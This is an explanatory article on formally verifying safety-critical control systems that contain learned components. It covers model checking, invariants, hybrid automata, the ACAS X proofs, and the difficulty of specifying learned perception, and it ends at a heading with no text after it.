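# Verifying learning-enabled components in safety-critical control systems

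## What does it mean to verify a control system that contains a learned component?

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it so that the process behaves as intended. A thermostat does this for a room's temperature, and an autopilot for an aircraft's course. A control system is safety-critical if its failure could injure or kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Verifying such a system, in the strict sense, means showing by mathematical argument or exhaustive computation that it meets a precise statement of what it must or must not do.

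Engineers have become very good at building such systems without machine learning. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jet travel in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Redundant equipment, heavy testing and regulation contributed to that record, as did verification. Developers of cars, aircraft and medical devices are now adding parts whose behaviour comes from training instead of rules written by people. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a set of examples or score well in trials. *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) calls such a part a learning-enabled component, shortened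 here to "learned component".

### The control loop

When a car brakes automatically for a barrier across the road, the car is the plant, meaning the thing being controlled. The sensors are a camera and perhaps a radar. Software estimates the distance to the barrier from their signals, and a controller decides how hard to brake. The brakes are the actuator, which turns that decision into force. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes how quickly the gap closes and therefore what the camera records next. The plant, sensors and controller form a closed loop because each affects the next. Errors can travel around this loop. If the distance estimate is too large, the car brakes late and is then closer to the barrier and moving faster than its designers planned, perhaps in a situation where the estimates are even worse.

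The state of a system is the set of values that, together with future inputs, determine what it can do next. In a simple model of the car, the state consists of distance d and speed v, where d falls at the rate v, and v falls at the rate of braking u (in symbols, d′ = −v and v′ = −u until the car stops). The state must include speed because a car with 30 metres left can stop easily at walking pace but not at 25 m/s. If the brakes respond with a delay, the state must also include the commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect. With constant braking, the car needs v²/2u metres to stop. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 8 m/s², that is 25 metres, and a half-second delay before the brakes take effect adds another 10.

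### Where the learned component sits

Perception is the obvious place for a learned component. A developer collects images, labels each one with the objects in it, and trains a neural network to produce the labels for new images. The rest of the software can stay conventional. For example, it might receive "barrier, 42 metres" and apply a braking rule that an engineer wrote. Xiang and colleagues call this arrangement mediated perception and contrast it with "behavior reflex" driving, where a single network, trained on recordings of human drivers, maps the camera image straight to a driving action. Such a network produces no intermediate distance estimate that anyone could check.

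A learned component can also be the control law, the rule that turns a measured state into an action. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. For the car, this would produce a network that takes in distance and speed and outputs a braking force. With only two input numbers, this network would be far easier to analyse than one that takes in a camera image with a million.

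Sometimes the network is a compressed lookup table. A designer computes the best action for every combination of conditions in advance and stores the answers. With 200 steps of distance and 80 of speed, the car's table has 16,000 entries. Add road grip, gradient and load at 50 steps each, and it has two billion. The on-board computer may not have room for that, so the developer trains a small network to reproduce the entries and installs it instead. The best-known example comes from ACAS-X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) notes that a number of later verification studies have used it as a benchmark. Unlike in the other uses, engineers can compare the network with the original table entry by entry, but this does not check the values the network computes between entries.

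The newest candidates are foundation models, very large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping them away from direct control. A foundation model would help build an explicit description of the scene, and other components that engineers can check for correctness would make the decisions.

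### Specification, safety property and operational domain

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For the car, it might be that the distance to the barrier stays above zero. Computer scientists call a requirement of this form a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of runs. A system has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can bring the run back into P. The car's requirement fits this definition because once the distance reaches zero, nothing the car does afterwards can undo the violation.

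Alpern and Schneider distinguish safety properties from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. An example of a liveness property is "After the barrier lifts, the car eventually drives on." No finite observation can refute this, because however long the car has been standing there, it could still move off. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten seconds", turns it into a safety property, because the failure can be observed once ten seconds have passed. They also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice, a specification that consists only of prohibitions may be satisfied by a useless machine, such as a car that never touches the barrier because it never leaves the garage.

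"Safety" has a different meaning in safety engineering. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that context. A safety property may have nothing to do with harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples requires that requests be served in the order they arrive. A car could also satisfy every safety property in its specification and still be dangerous if, for example, the specification left out cyclists.

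No car can keep clear of a barrier under all conditions. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance from 20 m/s doubles to 50 metres, so a collision is unavoidable if the barrier comes into view at 40 metres. A specification therefore comes with an operational domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work, for example a dry road, daylight, speed up to 20 m/s and a barrier visible from at least 60 metres. The industry's scale of driving automation uses the same idea. At Level 4, as the National Academies summarise it, a vehicle drives itself without human intervention inside predefined domains, which might be dry freeways by day, while Level 5 has no such restrictions. An engineer always proves a conditional statement, that every run meets the specification if the conditions of the domain hold.

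It also matters which part of the loop the specification describes. Tran and colleagues distinguish verifying the network alone, where the specification usually concerns its outputs, from verifying the whole loop, where it concerns the states of the plant. For example, "The distance estimate is never more than 3 metres too large" is a requirement on the network, while "The car never touches the barrier" is a requirement on the loop. Meeting the first ensures the second if the controller brakes fully as soon as the estimate falls to 39 metres. The true distance is then at least 36 metres, and the car travels 10 metres during the half-second delay and 25 while braking, so it stops with at least 1 metre to spare. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for a component that states what it needs from its surroundings and what its outputs should satisfy when those needs are met. They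 also warn that the contract is no guarantee by itself. The network must still be shown to keep within its 3 metres, which is the hard part for a network that reads camera images.

### Verification, validation and testing

Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is the right one. Suppose an engineer proves that the car always stops short of the barrier, but it brakes at full force every time and passengers suffer neck injuries. The verification was sound, but the specification was missing a requirement. Not everyone uses the terms this way. In an industrial robot example from *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), verification checks whether the model of the robot's controller can ever miss a deadline. Validation there appears to mean checking the model against the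 physical robot, since it can reveal overruns that lead the engineers to lengthen the control cycle or simplify the computation. That check is also necessary, but it tests the model's accuracy and doesn't show whether the requirements are right.

Validation also involves people. An engineer can list the possibilities for a system made up of a car and a barrier, at least in a model, and conventional verification explores that list. A town deciding whether to admit driverless cars is also a system, but its participants disagree about what it is for. Systems thinkers developed soft systems approaches for cases like this, which are methods of inquiry among the people concerned.

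Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on selected cases. A single failed test shows that the system violates its specification, but even a thousand passes provide little evidence about untested cases. Many industrial standards count testing as a form of verification, which is reasonable for a component with few possible inputs but misleading for one with many.

Test scores for a learned component need careful interpretation. The National Academies point out that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, whereas standards for critical subsystems call for failure rates below one in a billion. These two figures measure different things. The car's camera captures the barrier in many successive images, and one wrong label among them need not cause a crash. But if low sun blinds the camera for the whole approach, all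 the labels may be wrong together. An error rate per image does not show whether errors will be isolated or occur together. Zheng and colleagues make the same point in general terms, that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

Testing can involve the real car, whereas a proof is always about a model. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) explains that a guarantee satisfied by the model carries over to the real system if the assumptions connecting the model to that system and its surroundings hold. For the car, these assumptions include a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of no more than half a second. Worn tyres break the first assumption, even though the proof remains mathematically valid. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on cyber-physical systems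 (physical systems under computer control) from 2014 to 2024. They found that the papers often underspecify their assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state those about neural networks at all. When assumptions are unstated, readers can't tell from the guarantee when to stop relying on it.

### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

People often say that learned components resist verification because they are "non-deterministic". They may mean any of three things.

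In formal verification, nondeterminism means that a model permits more than one next step and attaches no probabilities to them. An engineer who does not know the road's exact grip can let the deceleration take any value between 7 and 8 m/s². The specification must then hold for every value in that range, so the engineer must plan for the longest braking distance, 28.6 metres instead of 25, however rare poor grip is. Xiang and colleagues mention a case in which the time a controller starts is nondeterministic. This kind of nondeterminism does not prevent verification, and engineers deliberately include it in their models to cover what they do not know.

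Random behaviour comes with probabilities. If a radar misses the barrier in one scan out of a hundred, and scans are independent, then three misses in a row have a probability of one in a million, and an engineer can prove a bound on the chance of a collision. That bound depends heavily on independence, and fog that causes one miss will probably cause the next. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) calls a process non-deterministic whenever the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can also describe the outcomes. Under these definitions, randomness is one kind of non-determinism, while verification papers mostly reserve "non-determinism" for choices without probabilities.

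There is also behaviour that nobody listed in advance. For example, a car might brake hard on an open motorway because the lorry ahead is carrying a striped barrier on its flatbed. The designers had not thought of lorries that carry barriers. The car might do the same thing every time, so neither choice nor chance is involved. The National Academies distinguish "closed worlds", environments that are fully mapped and modelled, from "open worlds", where a system will inevitably meet something new. Wider ranges and better probabilities do not help with a situation that the model cannot represent.

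A trained feedforward network, in which signals pass from input to output without looping back, normally computes a fixed function, so it returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and applies a simple rule, often "replace negative results by zero". For example, a unit with weights of −0.1 for distance and 0.2 for speed, and a constant of 1, always gives −3 + 4 + 1 = 2 at 30 metres and 20 m/s. However, Cooper and colleagues explain that the same training code can produce different models on different runs, partly through random sampling and partly because software such as PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, determines during the run how to execute the code.

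Some learned components can give different outputs for the same input. Language models usually draw their outputs at random. Some networks keep a memory of earlier inputs, which is then part of the system's state. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can produce slightly different rounding errors. Zheng and colleagues describe the neural parts of a control system as "stochastic" throughout, which suits a language model that samples its answers. For a fixed braking network, the word can only refer to how the network was trained or to uncertainty about its inputs.

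Because the network's function is fixed, the set of outputs it can produce for a given range of inputs is well defined, though it may be hard to compute. The road, the weather and the sensor noise can vary, so an engineer has to describe them, either as permitted next steps or as probabilities, before proving anything about the car.

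## How are conventional control systems verified by exploring their reachable states?

In model checking, an engineer specifies which steps a system can take, and a computer follows those steps from every permitted starting state to check whether any state it reaches is unsafe. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes a model checker as a tool that compares the reachable states of a model with a stated property. For a small model, the search is simple enough to do on paper.

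### The search

1. Put all permitted starting states on a waiting list and mark them as visited.
2. Take the oldest state off the list. If it is unsafe, stop and report the steps that led to it.
3. Otherwise, work out every state that could come next. Mark those not yet visited and add them to the list.
4. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, stop and report that the system is safe.

The search must end, because there are finitely many states and each joins the list at most once. Once the list is empty, every step from a visited state leads to another visited state, so no run can leave the visited states. If the search finds an unsafe state, the reported steps are a counterexample. Taking the oldest state on the list first makes that counterexample as short as possible.

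In a simple model of a level crossing, the train is away, approaching or on the crossing, and the gate is up or down, which makes six states. Either the train or the gate moves at each step. The gate can move at any time, except that a lock holds it down while a train is on the crossing. A signal lets the train enter only when the gate is down. The system starts with the train away and the gate up, and the unsafe state is the one where the train is on the crossing and the gate is up.

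| State taken from the list | Possible next states | New states |
|---|---|---|
| away, up | approaching, up; away, down | both |
| approaching, up | approaching, down | approaching, down |
| away, down | approaching, down; away, up | none |
| approaching, down | on crossing, down; approaching, up | on crossing, down |
| on crossing, down | away, down | none |

The list is now empty, and the search has reached five of the six states, all but the unsafe one. Without the signal, the train could also enter from "approaching, up", which gives a two-step counterexample in which the train approaches and then drives onto the crossing with the gate still up. If the engineer keeps the signal and removes the lock, the shortest counterexample has four steps. The gate comes down, the train approaches, the train enters, and the gate rises while the train is on the crossing.

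The model is nondeterministic. For example, when the train is approaching and the gate is down, either the train may enter or the gate may rise. A simulation would pick one of these steps, but the search follows both. Its result therefore holds for any timing of the train and gate, including combinations nobody thought to test.

The same model also permits a run in which the gate goes up and down forever while the train waits at the signal. This run violates no safety property. To rule it out, an engineer has to add a liveness property, and the model checker then searches for loops that the system could repeat forever.

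### State explosion

Three bits are enough to number the six states of the crossing. Each additional bit doubles the number of combinations, so n bits give 2ⁿ states. The number of reachable states also grows exponentially as independent crossings are added to the model. Ten crossings with five reachable states each have 5¹⁰ combined, about 9.8 million, which a laptop can search. Twenty crossings have about 95 trillion, which would take three years to search at a million states per second.

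A railway interlocking is the equipment in a station that prevents dangerous combinations of signals and points (the movable rails at a junction). *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) reports that the model checker NuSMV could handle a small Belgian station but gave no result in reasonable time for larger ones. It proposes splitting large stations into components and verifying each separately. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) notes that checking the code as configured for a specific station yields results for that station alone.

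A model checker can describe many states with one formula instead of listing them. "If the train is on the crossing, the gate is down" describes exactly the five reachable states. Twenty copies of that formula, one per crossing, together describe all 95 trillion. In symbolic model checking, the tool starts with a formula for the starting states, computes a formula for everything reachable in one more step, joins the two, and repeats until the formula stops changing. This works very well when the reachable states follow a pattern, but otherwise the formula can become as unmanageable as the list.

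ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026), in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, still count state explosion among the field's well-known problems. It has not put people off. They cite a survey of 328 research papers from 1989 to 2020, in which roughly half used model checking and two fifths dealt with interlockings.

### Invariants

An engineer can also prove safety without computing the reachable states, by finding an inductive invariant that excludes every unsafe state. An inductive invariant is a property that holds in every starting state and that no single step can break, so it holds forever, however many states there are.

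For the crossing, the property to prove is that the gate is down whenever a train is on the crossing. This holds at the start because the train is away. Only two kinds of step could break it. The signal prevents a train from entering while the gate is up, and the lock prevents the gate from rising while a train is on the crossing. With twenty crossings, the engineer makes this argument twenty times instead of examining 95 trillion states.

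A property can be true in every reachable state and still fail this test, because the test considers every state that satisfies the property, reachable or not. Suppose the lock depends on a memory bit, which the software switches on when a train enters and off when it leaves. The gate may rise only while the bit is off. A state with a train on the crossing, the gate down and the bit off is unreachable, but it satisfies the property. One step later the gate could be up, so the proof fails. The engineer has to add a second property, "whenever a train is on the crossing, the bit is on", and the two together pass. Finding such additional properties is the laborious part. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* proposes producing the simple ones from templates and leaving the more complex ones to a model checker.

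*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a typical interlocking has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states. Instead of exploring them all, SafeCap, a tool for checking British interlockings, checks about 50 invariants against some 10,000 possible state updates, in about 500,000 small proofs. The number of proofs grows in proportion to the size of the system.

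Over two years, the team applied SafeCap to 26 mainline interlockings. Six were trials, partly on data with planted errors, which the tool found in minutes where manual checking would have taken weeks. The other twenty were live projects. Some of the violations it reported were errors that needed correcting. Others were intentional, for example where a train has to be able to couple to another. Some were vulnerabilities, cases that other properties currently rule out but that a change to seemingly unrelated data could make possible. The tool also reported false positives, for much the same reason as with the memory bit. Where several sets of points always move together, the interlocking may test one section of track and treat the others as free, and the proof needs extra properties to justify this. Iliasov and colleagues developed the tool, and their report includes no independent audit.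 At the time, SafeCap supplemented manual checks and tests.

### Refinement in Event-B

SafeCap examines programs that engineers have already written, whereas Event-B is a modelling language that lets them use invariants during design. An Event-B model consists of variables and events. Each event has a guard, which states when the event may occur, and actions, which change the variables. The engineer writes the requirements as invariants. The software then generates proof obligations, which are statements that must be proved, such as that a particular event preserves a particular invariant.

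The engineer starts with a coarse model, proves its safety properties, and then adds detail in stages, a process called refinement. Every event in a more detailed model must either match behavior the coarser model permits or leave the coarser model's variables unchanged. "Gluing invariants" state how the new variables relate to the old ones. If all the proofs succeed, the detailed model inherits the coarse model's safety properties, so the engineer doesn't have to prove them again.

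In *Verification and Validation of System Requirements by Animation and Automated Formal Analysis*, Bicknell and Kanso model a clothes dryer at two levels of detail. In the coarse model, the dryer is on or off, and its door must be locked while it is on and unlocked while it is off. The detailed model replaces "on or off" with a switch and a humidity sensor, and a low humidity reading stops the dryer. Two proof obligations failed because, when the sensor stopped the dryer, the switch stayed on and the door stayed locked, which the coarse model forbids for a dryer that is off. None of the eight detailed requirements covered this case. Bicknell and Kanso added a requirement that a low reading also turns off the switch, and an action that unlocks the door. All the proofs then succeeded.

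The dryer is not safety-critical, but Event-B evolved from the B method, which ter Beek and colleagues say was used to develop safety-critical components of Line 14 of the Paris Metro. Bicknell and Kanso acknowledge that Event-B's tools are less suited to timing and continuous physical behaviour. They recommend simulating an Event-B model alongside a separate model of the physical process, but simulation covers only the cases that someone runs.

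### Continuous plants

A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so its states cannot all be listed. Engineers describe such systems with hybrid automata, which have a finite number of modes. In each mode, differential equations describe how the continuous values change. Conditions determine how long the system may stay in a mode and when it may jump to another, and a jump can reset some of the values.

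The car that brakes for a barrier has four modes. While it cruises, d′ = −v and v′ = 0. When the controller commands braking, the car enters a delay mode, which keeps the same equations and adds a clock that starts at zero, with t′ = 1. When the clock reaches half a second, the car jumps to the braking mode, where d′ = −v and v′ = −8. When v reaches zero, it jumps to the stopped mode.

The search now works with sets of states instead of single states. The tool starts with the set of all permitted starting states and computes a set containing every state the equations allow the system to reach from there during a short interval, perhaps a hundredth of a second. This set must cover the whole interval, not just the end, because a vehicle could pass through an unsafe state partway through. If part of the set meets the condition for a jump to another mode, the tool continues that part in the new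 mode. It repeats these steps until it finds no new states or reaches a time limit.

The exact sets usually have awkward shapes, so tools over-approximate them, which means replacing them with simpler sets, such as boxes, that are certain to contain them. Suppose the car approaches at any speed from 10 to 20 m/s, and the controller commands braking when the gap equals two seconds of travel, which is 20 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s. With the half-second delay, a car at 20 m/s needs 35 metres to stop, so it stops with 5 metres to spare, and slower cars have more room.

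The smallest box that contains all these states has gaps from 20 to 40 metres and speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. It also includes a 20-metre gap at 20 m/s, which would certainly lead to a crash, so the tool reports a possible collision even though the controller never allows that combination. Five narrower boxes, each covering 2 m/s of speed, remove the false alarm. The worst combination in the fastest box is a 36-metre gap at 20 m/s, which leaves 1 metre to spare, and the other boxes leave more.

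If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the true reachable set inside it, so a "safe" verdict is sound. An "unsafe" verdict may come from a state that the approximation added. To check, the engineer has to find an actual run that ends in the violation or repeat the analysis with tighter sets. *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, by Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, describes a tool that automates the second option for neural networks. It starts with fast, coarse sets and refines them only if they fail to prove the property.

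Some tools that compute "reachable sets" do not offer this guarantee. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also use the Verse library, which estimates from simulation data how far neighbouring trajectories can drift apart. Its guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimate is close to the truth with high probability. This is weaker than a proof, though it may be good enough for many purposes.

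Computing tighter sets cannot settle every case, because reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata in general. No algorithm can take any hybrid automaton and always determine correctly whether it reaches a given state. This is because a continuous variable can serve as unlimited memory. An automaton can store the number n as the value 1/2ⁿ, halve the value to count up and double it to count down. With two such counters and a finite number of modes, it can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability could therefore decide whether any given program ever halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

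The result does not apply to some restricted classes, such as automata whose only continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same speed and that jumps can only reset to zero. For the rest, engineers limit how far ahead the tool computes, accept that it may return "unknown" or never finish, or write a proof by hand and have a computer check each step.

### Checking an aircraft collision-avoidance table

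An industrial example of the last approach is *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), for which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked closely with the developers of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that also supplied the neural-network benchmark. They examined the version for airliners, which takes its advice from a table and contains no neural network. ACAS X advises pilots to climb, to descend or to refrain from either, in order to keep other aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It can't always succeed, for example when two aircraft meet head-on at the same height and are already too close for any advice to help.

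The team therefore worked out the conditions under which each piece of advice is safe. If the advice is "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The weakest compliant response follows a parabola and then a straight line, and every stronger response stays at or above that path. If the other aircraft remains more than 100 feet below the path, or more than 500 feet to the side, it is clear of every compliant response, so checking this one path is enough.

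They then modelled the encounter as a loop. In each pass, the system keeps its advice or issues any new advice that meets the safety condition, the pilot chooses any acceleration that complies, and both aircraft move according to differential equations. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the aircraft never come too close, however often the loop repeats. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, and presents a method that automatically derives the explicit formula for the safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X regions as a test case to show how a safety proof for one version of a model can carry over to another.

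The team then compared the table with the proven conditions at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming that pilots respond after three seconds, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3 percent), which are points where the table's advice fails the safety condition although some other available advice would pass. The remaining 97.7 percent includes points where no advice passes, so it does not measure how often the table's advice is safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) gives separate counts for about 196 billion points at which the system had not yet given any advice. Depending on the assumptions about the pilot, around 15 billion of these were counterexamples and 10 to 13 billion had no provably safe advice. The table's advice passed at the rest, roughly 86 percent.

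In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. Without any advice, they would have passed each other. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would have levelled off into the other aircraft's path, and the two would have come dangerously close about 20 seconds later. The team traced this largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers began improving. The 2016 paper describes a similar case that the developers had already found through simulation.

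Many of the counterexamples were false alarms because the original condition required advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a few seconds later. When the team allowed for a later correction, the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, again depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

The proof covers every position and speed in the model, but the table check covers only the grid points. In flight the system interpolates between those points, so it may recommend something inside a cell that it recommends at none of the cell's corners. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The comparison also assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the other aircraft flies in a straight line.

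*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) later dropped the straight-line assumption. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proves that under stated conditions one of them can always avoid a collision whatever the other does. It still has to limit how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because no strategy works against an aircraft that is strictly more agile.

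### The model and the specification

All these results depend on an adequate model and a correct specification. In the level-crossing model, a train leaves the crossing in a single step, but a real train takes time to clear it. If the sensor reports the train gone as soon as the locomotive has passed, the lock releases and the gate can rise while the last carriages are still crossing. The search cannot find this failure because the model has no state for a train that is half across. SafeCap has a similar risk when a drawing of the tracks is converted into a mathematical model, the only stage of its process that is not automatic. If that model differs from the real tracks, the proofs do not show that the real station is safe.

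The specification can be wrong even if the model is accurate. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to verify the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, partly because drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass red signals. SafeCap instead checks 55 signalling principles that experts designed to keep the risk acceptable. These principles vary between regions and change over time. In the level crossing example, the specification forbids a train on the crossing while the gate is up, but it would allow a train to cross after the gate has come down behind a car stalled on the tracks.

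## Why does this method fail when a component is learned?

To verify the level crossing, an engineer needs a precise requirement, a model of the train and the gate, and the rules that the designers wrote for the signal and the lock. When a component is learned, any of these may be missing, and computation time, rounding and retraining cause further problems. Some of these obstacles are fundamental and would remain even with faster computers, while others only increase the computation that verification needs.

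### The missing specification

Suppose the car must brake for pedestrians as well as barriers. An engineer would like to prove that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every image that contains one. The proof needs a definition of such images in terms of the network's inputs, which are perhaps a million numbers between 0 and 255, and nobody has such a definition. A pedestrian may be a child in a raincoat, a man carrying a wardrobe or a pair of legs below a car door. A formula that correctly separated images with pedestrians from images without them would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the developer could use it in place of the network.

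The National Academies raise the same question about cars in images and explain that, in practice, the training examples serve as the component's specification. This specification is always incomplete because developers cannot collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the assumption that an input "between" two examples should get an answer between theirs. A network can also fit its examples for the wrong reasons, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

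Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that the network's answer stays the same if the image changes only slightly. Robustness has a precise definition, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that accurate perception is what matters. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a road sign, and still does so after any slight change to the image, is robust for that image but wrong.

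Engineers can also write the requirement about the road instead of the image, as in the earlier example where the distance estimate must never be more than 3 metres too large. They have to choose such a requirement carefully. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the fatal 2018 collision in Arizona between an Uber self-driving car and a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. For several of those seconds, the car would still have met a requirement to detect every object in the road.

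As far as anyone knows, the lack of a definition in terms of pixels is a fundamental obstacle. It comes from the task rather than the training, since a programmer who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also have no definition to check it against.

### Can learned components be verified at all?

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his work on model checking, writes in *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) that modern machine-learning techniques "cannot be verified" because developers do not build them from requirements, such as a specification of how a dog looks different from a cat. He is also pessimistic about verifying the systems that contain them. A Californian research project proposed 28 abilities for self-driving cars, including responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash, and Sifakis sees no way to break these abilities down into properties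 that a tool could check.

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues take the opposite view in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, writing that neural networks "are not black boxes" but deterministic mathematical functions that are increasingly open to formal reasoning. Their evidence comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, whose developers trained 45 small networks to replace about two gigabytes of tables. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues combined five of these networks with a model of two aircraft flying at the same altitude and at constant speeds. For ten encounters, each with a range of starting positions, they proved that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

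Sifakis asks whether anyone can show that a component meets requirements that nobody has written, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ask whether a given function has a given property. Their property existed before the networks did, because aviation already had a definition of a near collision. A proof checks a finished function against a property, whether a programmer wrote the function or training produced it. Sifakis's conclusion is therefore too broad, since engineers can write a requirement after training and check the network against it. But the aircraft proof doesn't help verify a network that tells dogs from cats, and its ten encounters cover only part of what two aircraft can do, as the team acknowledges.

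Determinism does not distinguish learned components from conventional ones either, because the usual network, with fixed weights, is deterministic. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that traditional verification struggles with the "non-deterministic, high-dimensional" behaviour of learned controllers, but for such a network only the high dimensionality is a real difficulty.

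### The missing model of the world

Because the requirement is about the road, an engineer checking the 3-metre limit has to know which images the camera can produce when the barrier is, say, 42 metres away. The ACAS Xu networks take two speeds, a distance and two angles as inputs, and a few lines of geometry derive the distance and angles from the aircraft's positions and headings. A similar calculation for the camera would have to account for the barrier's paint, the position of the sun, wet asphalt, dirt on the lens and everything else in view.

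Engineers usually model unknown behaviour as nondeterminism, so the engineer might permit every image at every distance. This model certainly includes the camera's actual behaviour, but it also lets the camera record an empty road when the barrier is 5 metres away, so the tool would report a possible collision for any controller that relies on the camera. The number of possible images is also enormous. With a million values per image, it has about 2.4 million digits.

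A useful model has to permit fewer images, but then nobody can prove that it includes every image the camera will record. A simulator can generate images from a description of the scene, but the National Academies warn of "sim-to-real shift", a mismatch between simulated training data and what the system encounters after deployment. A proof about simulated images may not hold for real ones for the same reason. Narrowing the operational domain helps only if the car can detect when it is leaving that domain. If it uses a learned component to recognise fog, for example, that component will sometimes be wrong too.

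Every model leaves something out, but an engineer can repair the level crossing model by adding a state for a train that is half across. For a warehouse with fixed lighting and a known stock of objects, modelling the camera images may be mostly a matter of effort. On a public street, new kinds of objects keep appearing, so no list of additions could make the model complete, even in principle.

### Do images have edge cases?

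Engineers often call the situations they failed to foresee "edge cases", a term from conventional software, where testers concentrate on the limits of the permitted inputs. If a form accepts ages from 0 to 120, they try −1, 0, 120 and 121. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems*, argue that the term does not suit learned perception, because images have no clearly identifiable boundary and nobody can specify what a maximum or minimum "human" looks like. They prefer "Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios". Their example is face recognition, where datasets were built without considering people wearing masks against COVID-19.

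Each pixel value has a minimum and a maximum, so the claim is wrong if taken literally. But the extremes are images such as an all-black or all-white one, and testing those reveals little about pedestrians. The claim is more convincing if it means that no one knows how to define "human" in terms of pixels.

Edge cases still have a meaning for image data, because engineers can describe an image by the scene it shows, and scenes have measurable limits. If the operational domain covers speeds up to 20 m/s and requires a barrier to be visible from at least 60 metres, then a barrier that comes into view at exactly 60 metres when the car is doing 20 m/s is an edge case in the ordinary sense. Similarly, the National Academies recommend that designers specify "dimensions of variability", such as the height, width, colour and speed of other vehicles, and vary the data along them. Designers should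 also "surround" the operational domain with examples from outside it, so that a detector can learn to recognise when the system has left the domain.

Knowing the limits still helps less than it does with conventional software. A programmer's rule changes its behaviour at thresholds, so mistakes tend to collect there, but a network can fail far from any limit. For example, deliberate changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network give a completely different answer. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

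Testers also have to think of the right dimensions. "Share of the face covered" has a minimum and a maximum like any other dimension, but nobody would test it before someone had thought of masks. The National Academies note that developers cannot check before deployment whether their data vary in all the important ways. The difficulty is foreseeing what will matter, as it was with the lorry carrying a barrier. Al-Shareefy and colleagues suggest that it depends on the software being non-deterministic, but it arises with deterministic software too.

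### The number of cases

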